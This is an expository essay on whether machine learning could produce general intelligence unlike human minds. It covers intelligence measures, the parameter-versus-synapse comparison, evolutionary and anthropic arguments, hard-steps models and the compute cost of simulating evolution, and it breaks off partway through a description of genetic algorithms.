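# Whether machine learning can produce general minds unlike human ones, and what comparing parameters with synapses shows

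## General minds, human minds, and the two numbers being compared

Machine learning builds software by automatically adjusting numbers until a program does well on some measure, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. It is an optimisation process, meaning a procedure that repeatedly changes a system so that it scores better. Biological evolution is another, and it produced the human brain without foresight. The engineers who train a neural network do not plan its details either. They choose a general design, the data and the measure of success, and the training procedure determines the rest.

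The parallel raises the questions of whether an optimisation process that nobody steers in detail can produce a general mind in a machine, and whether such a mind would resemble a human one. Discussions of both often compare the number of parameters in a model, which are its adjustable values, with the number of synapses in a brain, which are the connections between its cells. Judging that comparison requires some idea of what "general" means, how it is measured, and what each number measures.

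### Competence and likeness

In the functional sense, a mind is a system that represents its situation, reasons and acts towards ends. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a philosophical paper on language models, describes minds in similar terms, by their internal representations of the world and their dispositions to act. Under one condition it considers, an inner state counts as a representation only if it carries information about the world and helps cause the system's behaviour.

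The two questions above concern what a system can do and how it does it, and neither answer implies that the system is conscious. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan leans towards the view that high intelligence does not require consciousness. He also suggests that consciousness has several aspects which occur together in people but could occur separately in a machine, so a system might be aware of its surroundings but incapable of suffering.

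General competence is the ability to do well on a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Human-likeness is how closely a system's inner workings, errors and motives resemble a person's. A system can be high in one and low in the other.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue sits low on both axes. It searched enormous numbers of positions, which no person does, and it could do nothing but play chess. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat, would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers rebuilt it. A person sits high on both axes. So would a simulated copy of a human brain, a hypothetical program that reproduced one person's brain cells and all their connections closely enough to behave as that person does. It would think like a human even though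 it ran on silicon.

Current language models are harder to place. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that when it appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1% and people scored 100%. Within six months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the software around a model that manages things like its memory, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. The same article adds that the model lost whatever it learned during a run when the run ended. These results put such models high on competence, with gaps that would be very strange in a person. Their human-likeness is much less clear, because although they learned from human writing and write fluently, fluent writing reveals little about the process that produces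 it.

The best-known test of machine intelligence, Alan Turing's imitation game, conflates generality with likeness to humans. A machine passes if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Legg and Hutter repeat the common criticism that this tests humanness, since a machine does better by pretending to be slow at arithmetic and by faking typing errors. Programs in the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the game, did well by imitating human fallibility, though they had very little competence of any kind.

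### Measuring generality without reference to people

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to a person, a program or an animal. After surveying dozens of definitions by psychologists and computer scientists, they settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

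- π (pi) is the agent. It can be anything that takes in the history so far and picks a next action, including a person pressing keys.
- μ (mu) is one environment, such as a game or a puzzle. At each turn it sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
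- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect, on average, in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add all of these up", and Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

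In a made-up example, an environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, so an agent that earns half the possible reward there adds 0.0625 to its total. An environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth, so even perfect play there adds almost nothing. Deep Blue earns its reward in one fairly complex environment and fails in the simple ones, so its total is tiny. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because that learner earns reward from simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

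The weighting is the contested part. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the idea of performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Some weighting is still necessary, because there are infinitely many environments and no way to count them all equally, and the choice affects which agents score higher. Even "simplest" depends on the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of a language built around lists, which would favour environments made of lists and the agents that handle them well.

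Υ also cannot be calculated exactly, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. Legg and Veness approximated it by generating random programs in a language with few symbols, discarding those that ran too long, treating the rest as environments and averaging an agent's rewards. The random draw applies the weights automatically, because each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a given program. This method works for simple learning algorithms but gives no usable figure for a person. Legg and Hutter say they do not know how well a person would do. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they allow that some machine learning algorithms might not be far behind.

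### Measuring it by human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each of them. The paper takes its ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

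| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

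These scores are more than a year old, and Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition lists no later model. The uneven profile matters more than the totals. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weights let a system earn points for speed while it retains nothing between sessions, and he doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They write that a system with no long-term storage could score 90% overall and still suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says the definition provides a precise standard of comparison but leaves open whether performing well in response to prompts is enough.

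Anyone can apply this definition to a real system, which is its main advantage over Legg and Hutter's formula. But it measures competence at the kinds of things humans do, and a non-human mind may be strong at other things.

The scale has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, which cover arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and a system that settled questions no mathematician could answer would get the same score. The list of abilities is also fixed. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, which may include some that people lack, and a battery built from human test results contains no items for those.

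Testing conditions can also hide a model's strengths. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe an experiment in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompts, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, list reliance on benchmarks meant for humans as one of five assumptions that may be holding the field back.

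Evaluators may also mark a system down for using an unfamiliar method. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a network that has learned to add by a general procedure different from the one people use. They argue that the network is competent at addition if its procedure works on numbers it was not trained on. A giant table of memorised sums would not be competent, because it fails on any sum it does not contain.

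Human tests can also overrate a machine. A psychologist who gives someone an IQ test can safely assume that the person does not rely on special-purpose tricks for answering IQ questions. Legg and Hutter observe that this assumption is unsafe for computers. A high score on human tests is therefore only partial evidence that a system is generally competent, and even weaker evidence that it thinks as people do.

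### What a parameter is

A parameter is one adjustable number in a neural network. The smallest useful example has two inputs and one output. It multiplies each input by a parameter, usually called a weight, and adds the results:

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Suppose the weights start at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.2, the inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and the right answer is 1. The output is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is 0.9 too low. Squaring that difference gives an error of 0.81.

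Gradient descent computes how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. In this example, the slope for each weight is twice the miss times that weight's input. For w₁ it is 2 × (−0.9) × 1 = −1.8, and for w₂ it is 2 × (−0.9) × 2 = −3.6. Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight lowers the error, and w₂ has twice the effect because its input is twice as large. Gradient descent then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, w₁ rises by 0.09 to 0.59 and w₂ rises by 0.18 to −0.02. The new output is 0.59 − 0.04 = 0.55, and the error drops from 0.81 to about 0.20.

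Large networks arrange many such units in layers and pass each sum through a nonlinear function, but a training step is still the same operation, applied to billions of weights at once. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

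Evolutionary search would instead improve the little network by making many copies with random changes to w₁ and w₂, keeping the copies whose outputs came closest to 1, and repeating this with those as parents. It needs only a score for each copy because it never computes a slope.

### What a synapse is

People have compared artificial neural networks with brains from the beginning. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the foundation of these networks to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off.

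A real nerve cell, or neuron, sends brief electrical pulses along a fibre to junctions with other cells, called synapses. At most synapses, the pulse makes the fibre release a chemical, which crosses a tiny gap and shifts the receiving cell's voltage. A synapse's strength is the size of the shift one pulse produces, so it scales an incoming signal much as w₁ does. If enough signals arrive close together, the receiving cell fires its own pulse.

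Learning changes these strengths. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes some of the mechanisms. The NMDA receptor responds strongly only when the chemical glutamate arrives while the receiving cell is already partly active, so it detects coincidences. When the receiving cell fires, the pulse also travels back into its branches and lets calcium in, which allows individual synapses to change. Neuroscientists summarise the outcome in simple rules, such as the Hebbian rule, under which a synapse grows stronger when the cells on both sides are active together. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the change also depends on the order of events. The synapse typically strengthens if the incoming pulse arrives just before the receiving cell fires, and weakens if it arrives just after.

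Both rules use only information available at the synapse. Gradient descent instead works backward from the error at the network's output to compute a correction for every weight.

### Powers of ten and FLOP

Researchers write counts of parameters and synapses as powers of ten because the full numbers are unwieldy. The exponent is the number of zeros after the 1, so 10³ is a thousand, 10⁹ a billion and 10¹² a trillion. Multiplying two powers of ten adds their exponents and dividing subtracts them, so 10¹⁴ is a hundred times 10¹². Each factor of ten is called an order of magnitude.

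Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Running the two-input network once takes two multiplications and one addition, or three FLOP. A total in FLOP measures how much computation is done, and FLOP per second measures how fast a machine does it. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need 10¹⁰ seconds, a little over 300 years, to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

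## The argument that evolution shows general intelligence can be built

One argument that machines could have general intelligence is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so people, who can plan, ought to be able to produce it too. This argument does not depend on counting parameters or synapses.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) gave an early version of this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He described evolution and technology as essentially the same kind of search, since both try many possibilities, keep the best and combine successes. If something exists in nature, he reasoned, designing an equally good version cannot be impossibly difficult. He drew an analogy with birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

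Moravec also thought researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems and mainly lacked processing power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, calls that claim "simply false" and expresses doubt that the ideas of the time would guarantee human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. This objection does not weaken the flight analogy, because a thing can be possible to build before anyone knows how to build it.

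### The premises and their critics

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out formally. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, people can produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level artificial intelligence before long.

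"Before long" means within centuries. Things that might prevent it include disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, and deliberate efforts to stop them. Chalmers counts a system as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average person. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so the conclusion does not depend on whether the machine is conscious.

Chalmers added the words about mechanism and miracles to make the disagreement clearer. Anyone who thinks that evolution needed supernatural help, a non-mechanical process or extraordinary luck has to reject the first premise. Without those words, they could agree that evolution produced intelligence but deny that people could copy the process.

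The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky rejects the second premise, suggesting that evolution may have depended on more complexity than people could reproduce artificially in the time allowed. Chalmers, in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, answers that an artificial process only has to resemble evolution in the ways that matter for producing intelligence, and could take a very different route. He admits that he has no knockdown argument that this is achievable, but says he would be surprised if it were not.

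Some of Chalmers's other critics attack different arguments. Awret's *Introduction* (2012) to a journal symposium on Chalmers's article reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield denies that the brain is a machine people will be able to emulate, and that Francis Heylighen seems to agree. Their objection applies to Chalmers's separate argument that people could build AI by copying a brain. The AI researcher Drew McDermott questions a later stage of Chalmers's case, doubting that a method which reached human level could go on to surpass it.

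The most detailed challenge comes from Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. They accept that evolution produced human intelligence, and they break Chalmers's second premise into smaller steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then it is not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolution to produce, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce.
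4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
5. Therefore, engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The comparison between evolution and engineers is plausible. Shulman points out in the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that supersonic flight and nuclear fission are relatively hard for evolution and relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Engineers have theory and foresight, so a problem should be no harder for them than it was for evolution. But Shulman and Bostrom caution that confidence in engineers needs evidence from outside the argument. Someone confident enough that engineers can solve any problem would not need the example of evolution.

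Their main concern is the move from "evolution produced it" to "it is not hard for evolution to produce".

### Why the existence of humans may prove little

Suppose that intelligence arises on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Every civilisation would still find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet, because the other planets would have nobody to observe that it hadn't. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in situations that contain observers.

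Shulman contrasts intelligence with biological sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, people would not expect to share a planet with animals that use it, so the presence of these animals is good evidence that sonar is not so hard to evolve. But people would find human intelligence on their planet however hard it was to evolve.

An example shows how much depends on this. Suppose the universe has 10²⁰ suitable planets and two hypotheses seem equally likely at the start, one that intelligence arises on 1 in 10 of them and the other that it arises on 1 in 10 billion.

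The naive approach treats Earth as a suitable planet drawn at random. The chance that such a planet has intelligent life is 10⁻¹ under the first hypothesis and 10⁻¹⁰ under the second, so the existence of humans seems to favour "1 in 10" by a billion to one.

However, Earth is not a randomly chosen planet, because the people asking the question could only have been on a planet where intelligence arose. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and the two leading proposals lead to opposite conclusions.

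### The Self-Sampling Assumption

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should treat themselves as randomly chosen members of their reference class. This is the group of observers they count as relevantly like them, such as "humans" or "intelligent beings that evolved".

If intelligence arises on 1 in 10 planets, evolved intelligent beings live on 10¹⁹ planets; if it arises on 1 in 10 billion, they live on only 10¹⁰. In both cases, all of them find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. This observation has a probability of 1 under either hypothesis, so it does not change the odds between them.

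This result holds only if the universe is very large. With only 1,000 suitable planets, the "1 in 10 billion" hypothesis would imply about a one in ten million chance that any observers exist, so their existence would be strong evidence against that hypothesis. With 10²⁰ planets, observers are practically certain to exist under both hypotheses.

The main objection to SSA is that its answers depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. In the example, widening the class to include every animal would bring back the billion-to-one ratio. If intelligence were extremely rare, almost all animals would live on planets without it, so a randomly chosen animal would be very unlikely to share a planet with a civilisation.

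### The Self-Indication Assumption

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over those on which few do, other things being equal. Applying it means multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers whose situation is indistinguishable from your own, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

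If each planet with intelligence has the same number of such observers, there are 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 10⁹ times as many of them under "1 in 10" as under the other hypothesis, so SIA restores the billion-to-one ratio in favor of "1 in 10".

Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to show how the two assumptions differ. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them discovers that her room number is between 1 and 10. Under SSA, with everyone in the reference class, she should assign heads a probability of 100/101, because everyone created after heads is in rooms 1 to 10, but only 1% of those created after tails are. Under SIA, she should have thought tails 100 times more likely before she saw her room number, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her room number favors heads by the same factor, so heads and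 tails become equally likely.

An attraction of SIA is that the choice of reference class no longer matters. A larger class contains more observers, which raises a hypothesis's probability, but it also makes any one person's observations a smaller share of the class, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The main objection is that SIA leads to enormous confidence about the world on almost no evidence. Shulman and Bostrom consider someone whose other evidence makes "1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰" a trillion trillion times more probable than easy intelligence. Under SIA, that person should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. Anyone who gives a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must also become certain that they live in one. Chalmers is still fairly sympathetic to SIA, and its defenders can accept these consequences,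 but they are a lot to accept in order to defend a premise about evolution.

SIA also does not favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because if it arose quickly and reliably, fewer civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth with no sign of aliens. The number of observers might also not be proportional to the number of planets where intelligence evolved. If advanced civilisations can run simulations containing conscious observers, a few civilisations per galaxy might create nearly as many observers as a galaxy crowded with them. The billion-to-one ratio in the example could then be much smaller. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA still rules out extreme rarity, but that intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

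### Intelligence that evolved separately

Under SSA, the argument that intelligence evolves easily needs evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee. Observers will always find that their own ancestors had the traits intelligence requires, but they will not necessarily find similar traits in other branches of the tree of life. Finding them there is therefore some evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

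In Shulman and Bostrom's example, it is initially equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of otherwise similar planets with observers. Finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. The same reasoning applies to intelligent animals whose abilities evolved independently of ours.

The most striking case is the octopus, whose last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probes the bowl, retreats to its lair and returns several times, and finally holds the bowl with three tentacles, pulls out the cork with a fourth and eats the lobster.

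Crows and humans last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Moravec noted that birds do some complex kinds of learning in brain regions that mammals lack, while mammals rely on the cortex for them. Elephants, which last shared an ancestor with humans about 100 million years ago, also use tools, and Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that describes them as comparable to the non-human great apes.

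Apes are weaker evidence of separate evolution, because humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor about 6 million years ago and probably inherited much of their intelligence from it. Apes are more useful for judging how large the last step to human intelligence was. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) cite a comparison of species which found that every higher human ability has precursors in other animals. They regard most of the differences between humans and other animals as matters of degree.

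Together, these cases are good evidence that evolution can get from a primitive nervous system to flexible learning and tool use without extraordinary luck. They don't rule out that earlier or later steps required such luck.

The luck may have come earlier. Nervous systems appear to have evolved only once, so they could have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. Some obscure feature of the common ancestor's nerve cells could also have made all later animal intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but they all use proteins called opsins and share some regulatory genes that the common ancestor already had.

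Crow and octopus brains may work in ways that cannot be extended to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are very difficult to adapt to anything else. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weak evidence that the last stage of its evolution was hard. The first species to reach it may have prevented others from following, and humans may have driven rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction.

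### The timing of hard steps

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that it will remain habitable for a little over a billion more. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that humans' late arrival suggests intelligence is rare. Nobody knows how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, and there is no obvious reason for that time to be close to a planet's lifetime. If it were much shorter, humans would probably have appeared early. Carter concluded that it is probably much longer, and that intelligence evolved on Earth only by luck.

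That counts against the idea that intelligence evolves very easily. But the model based on Carter's argument also limits how many hard steps there could have been. In this model, a hard step is a necessary transition that would, on average, take longer than the whole time a planet stays habitable.

The economist Robin Hanson explained the model with locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error, and we hear only about the people who succeed. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. In one successful run, the three slowest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, and these times don't show which lock was hardest. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would open in a similar time in the successful runs. An hour is so short compared with a million years that the lock is about equally likely to open at any moment in that hour.

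Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly across a planet's habitable lifetime, with a similar gap left at the end. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the formula:

expected time of step m = m × T ÷ (n + 1)

Here T is the habitable lifetime and n is the number of hard steps. If the appearance of humans was the last step, the formula simplifies, and the best estimate of n is the time already used divided by the time left. Carter assumed a lifetime of 10 billion years, which gives 4.5 ÷ 5.5, or about one hard step. With 1.1 billion years left, the answer is 4.5 ÷ 1.1, or about four. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) notes that a longer habitable future means proportionally fewer hard steps.

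The model also gives an upper limit on the number of hard steps. Among planets that complete all n steps, the share that finish within a fraction f of the habitable lifetime is fⁿ. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable lifetime. With seven hard steps, about 21% of successful planets (0.8⁷) would have finished that early. With 20 steps it would be about 1%, and with 100 steps about two in ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there were probably fewer than eight hard steps, so a long series of lucky accidents cannot explain human intelligence.

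They also infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. If there were four hard steps and the last has just happened, the chance that any of the other three fell within the past 6 million years is about 3 × 6 ÷ 4,500, or 0.4%.

However, the model limits only the number of hard steps, not how hard each one was. A step with a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of happening would leave the same timing as a moderately hard one, so the record is consistent with a single extremely unlikely step.

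Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Scientists have often considered these improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that other instances may have died out without leaving recognisable fossils. One kind of amoeba acquired photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, separately from the ancestor of plants, and only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out over half a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly have missed the significance of their fossils. The first organisms to fill a niche may also have kept others out. On this view, humans appeared late because Earth's environment took billions of years to become suitable for them. Mills and colleagues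 present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

Watson defends a reduced version of the model. He accepts that some steps set off slow changes to the planet, such as the build-up of oxygen, and that the next step could not occur until those changes were complete. Allowing 1.5 billion years for such delays lowers his estimate from four hard steps to two or three. The steps he suggests are photosynthesis, complex cells and the emergence of humans.

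If Mills and colleagues are right, intelligence was slow to evolve but not improbable, as the argument about machines requires. If Watson is right, one of the improbable steps may lie between other animals and humans. That would weaken the argument more than an improbable step earlier in evolution, because engineers have to cross the same gap but can avoid many of the earlier difficulties. Shulman notes, for example, that nobody needs to invent multicellular life to build a computer.

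### A later estimate of the correction

A common way to forecast AI is to treat the total computation that evolution performed as an upper limit on what general intelligence should require. In the forum question *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil asks whether selection effects undermine this method. If Earth was one success among a vast number of failures, the true requirement could be much larger.

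Erdil offers a partial defence based on timing. The transition from apes to humans took only a few million years, which seems too quick for a hard step. But this argument depends on when the wait began. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. If he is right, the wait was long enough to be consistent with a hard step, and the speed of the final transition is little evidence against one.

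The same discussion includes a rough calculation of the size of the correction. Based on Hanson's estimate of how far apart expanding civilisations are, the chance of one arising on a given planet in 10 billion years is about 10⁻²⁰. With N hard steps, the chance of success grows in proportion to time raised to the power N, so reaching roughly even odds takes 10^(20/N) times as long. Hanson estimates about ten hard steps, which would make the computing estimate 100 times larger, rather than the 10²⁰ times that the low chance alone might suggest.

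The correction is much larger if there were fewer steps. With Watson's three steps, it would be about 5 million, and with two, it would be 10 billion. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists the adjustment as up to six orders of magnitude. All these figures are based on the assumptions that the hard-steps model is correct and that extra computing can substitute for extra time on one planet. Erdil remained unsure whether the problem was solved.

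### What the conclusion covers

Shulman and Bostrom find that the self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly supports the premise that intelligence is not hard to evolve, while the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives mixed and perhaps moderate support. After reading their paper, Chalmers still considered the evolutionary argument worth taking seriously, but secondary to the argument from brain emulation. That seems fair, because the evolutionary argument makes it more likely that people can build general intelligence but falls well short of proving it.

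Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that general intelligence can be built. Chalmers says it does not tell us how people will first build such a system, and he mentions brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning as possibilities. Whether gradient descent on large networks is enough is a separate question, and the test results of trained models, such as those on ARC-AGI-3, are much more direct evidence about it than evolutionary history is.

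The argument does not show how much computing power it would take to build general intelligence, either. Shulman and Bostrom also examined a version in which people rerun evolution on computers, and found that a straightforward simulation would need far more computing power than anyone could expect to have.

Even if general intelligence can be built, it may not think like a person. Octopuses, crows and humans solve some of the same problems with very differently organised brains, so biological evolution has reached similar abilities by different routes. Chalmers expects that artificial evolution and machine learning could also depart from the human route. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that any machine would match people evenly across all abilities unless it closely copied a human brain, because software had already surpassed people in many fields when they wrote.

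## Simulating evolution on computers: cost and results so far

The version of the evolutionary argument in which people rerun evolution on computers also assumes that they will soon have enough computing power to repeat the relevant part of evolution. To test that assumption, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate every nervous system that has ever lived.

### The cost of repeating evolution

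The estimate multiplies the number of neurons alive at one time by the computation needed to simulate a neuron for one second and by the length of time nervous systems have existed.

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons because an evolutionary search has to test every candidate, and testing a brain means running it. Insects dominate the count. About 10¹⁹ of them are alive at once, and if each had the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, they would have 10²⁴ in total. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom then multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which brings the total to 10²⁵. Humans barely affect this total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people with under 10¹¹ neurons each, or fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

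The amount of computation needed per neuron is much less certain. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP per simulated second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million, and dividing each cell into many compartments multiplies that by 1,000 to 10,000. A more abstract model that treats groups of neurons as units could take 100 to 1,000 times less computation than the simple one. Estimates therefore range from about 1 to about 10¹⁰ FLOP.

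For the duration, Shulman and Bostrom allow a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed.

| | Most abstract model | Simple neurons | Most detailed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| FLOP per neuron per second | 1 | 10³ | 10¹⁰ |
| Seconds in a billion years | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

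Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to run at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to finish the simulation in one year. Their own factors multiply to 10³⁴ at the low end, so the published lower figure seems to be a thousand times too small.

The largest known training run of 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that Our World in Data publishes. The lowest total in the table is over 300 trillion times larger. Next to a gap of that size, two problems with the data matter little. About half of the notable models in the database have no figure, so a bigger run may exist, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* gives the least certain estimates an error margin of 31-fold in either direction.

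In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom wrote that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. Ordinary computers then took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. Computation used for notable training runs has grown much faster, by about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold every 19 months. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate, they would reach the lowest total in about 23 years and the simple-neuron total in about 28. But much of the growth comes from rising spending, which cannot continue indefinitely. In the median projection of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), investment slows after 2030 as power and chips run short.

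### What could change the estimate

Natural selection is an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Much of it acts on unrelated traits, such as defences against parasites. Better brains also use more energy and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Engineers could select directly for intelligence, order the tests by difficulty and avoid mutations that are always lethal.

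Researchers simulating evolution could shorten the generations, because they might be able to judge a candidate's ability from a brief test instead of simulating its whole lifetime. Candidates would not need living cells or realistic bodies, and many AI programs already learn in abstract settings such as simple games.

Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate the total saving, which they say might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 10 orders would reduce 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP to a task still more than 30 million times as large as the GPT-6 Astra run. A saving of 25 orders would leave 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a machine performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would finish in about nine hours. Nobody has evolved a general intelligence on a computer, so either the possible savings are smaller or nobody knows how to achieve them.

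Simulating the environment could increase the computation required. The estimate covers only nervous systems, but simulated organisms would also need a world to act in. If that world had to be accurate at the microscopic level, the simulation would be infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom think this unlikely, and find it plausible that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. Robots could learn in the real world instead, but only in real time, so important steps might take millions of years. The computation required would also be far greater if intelligence on Earth was a lucky accident.

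### How an evolutionary algorithm works

A genetic algorithm is a common form of evolutionary search that represents each candidate as a string of symbols, much as DNA does. Stuy and Weddington (2026), in *L-System Genetic Encoding for Scalable Neural Network Evolution*, describe a simple version:

1. Generate a population of random strings.
2. Build the candidate that each string describes, test it and give it a score.
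3. Choose parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. If four strings score 1, 2, 3 and 4, their chances in each draw are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.
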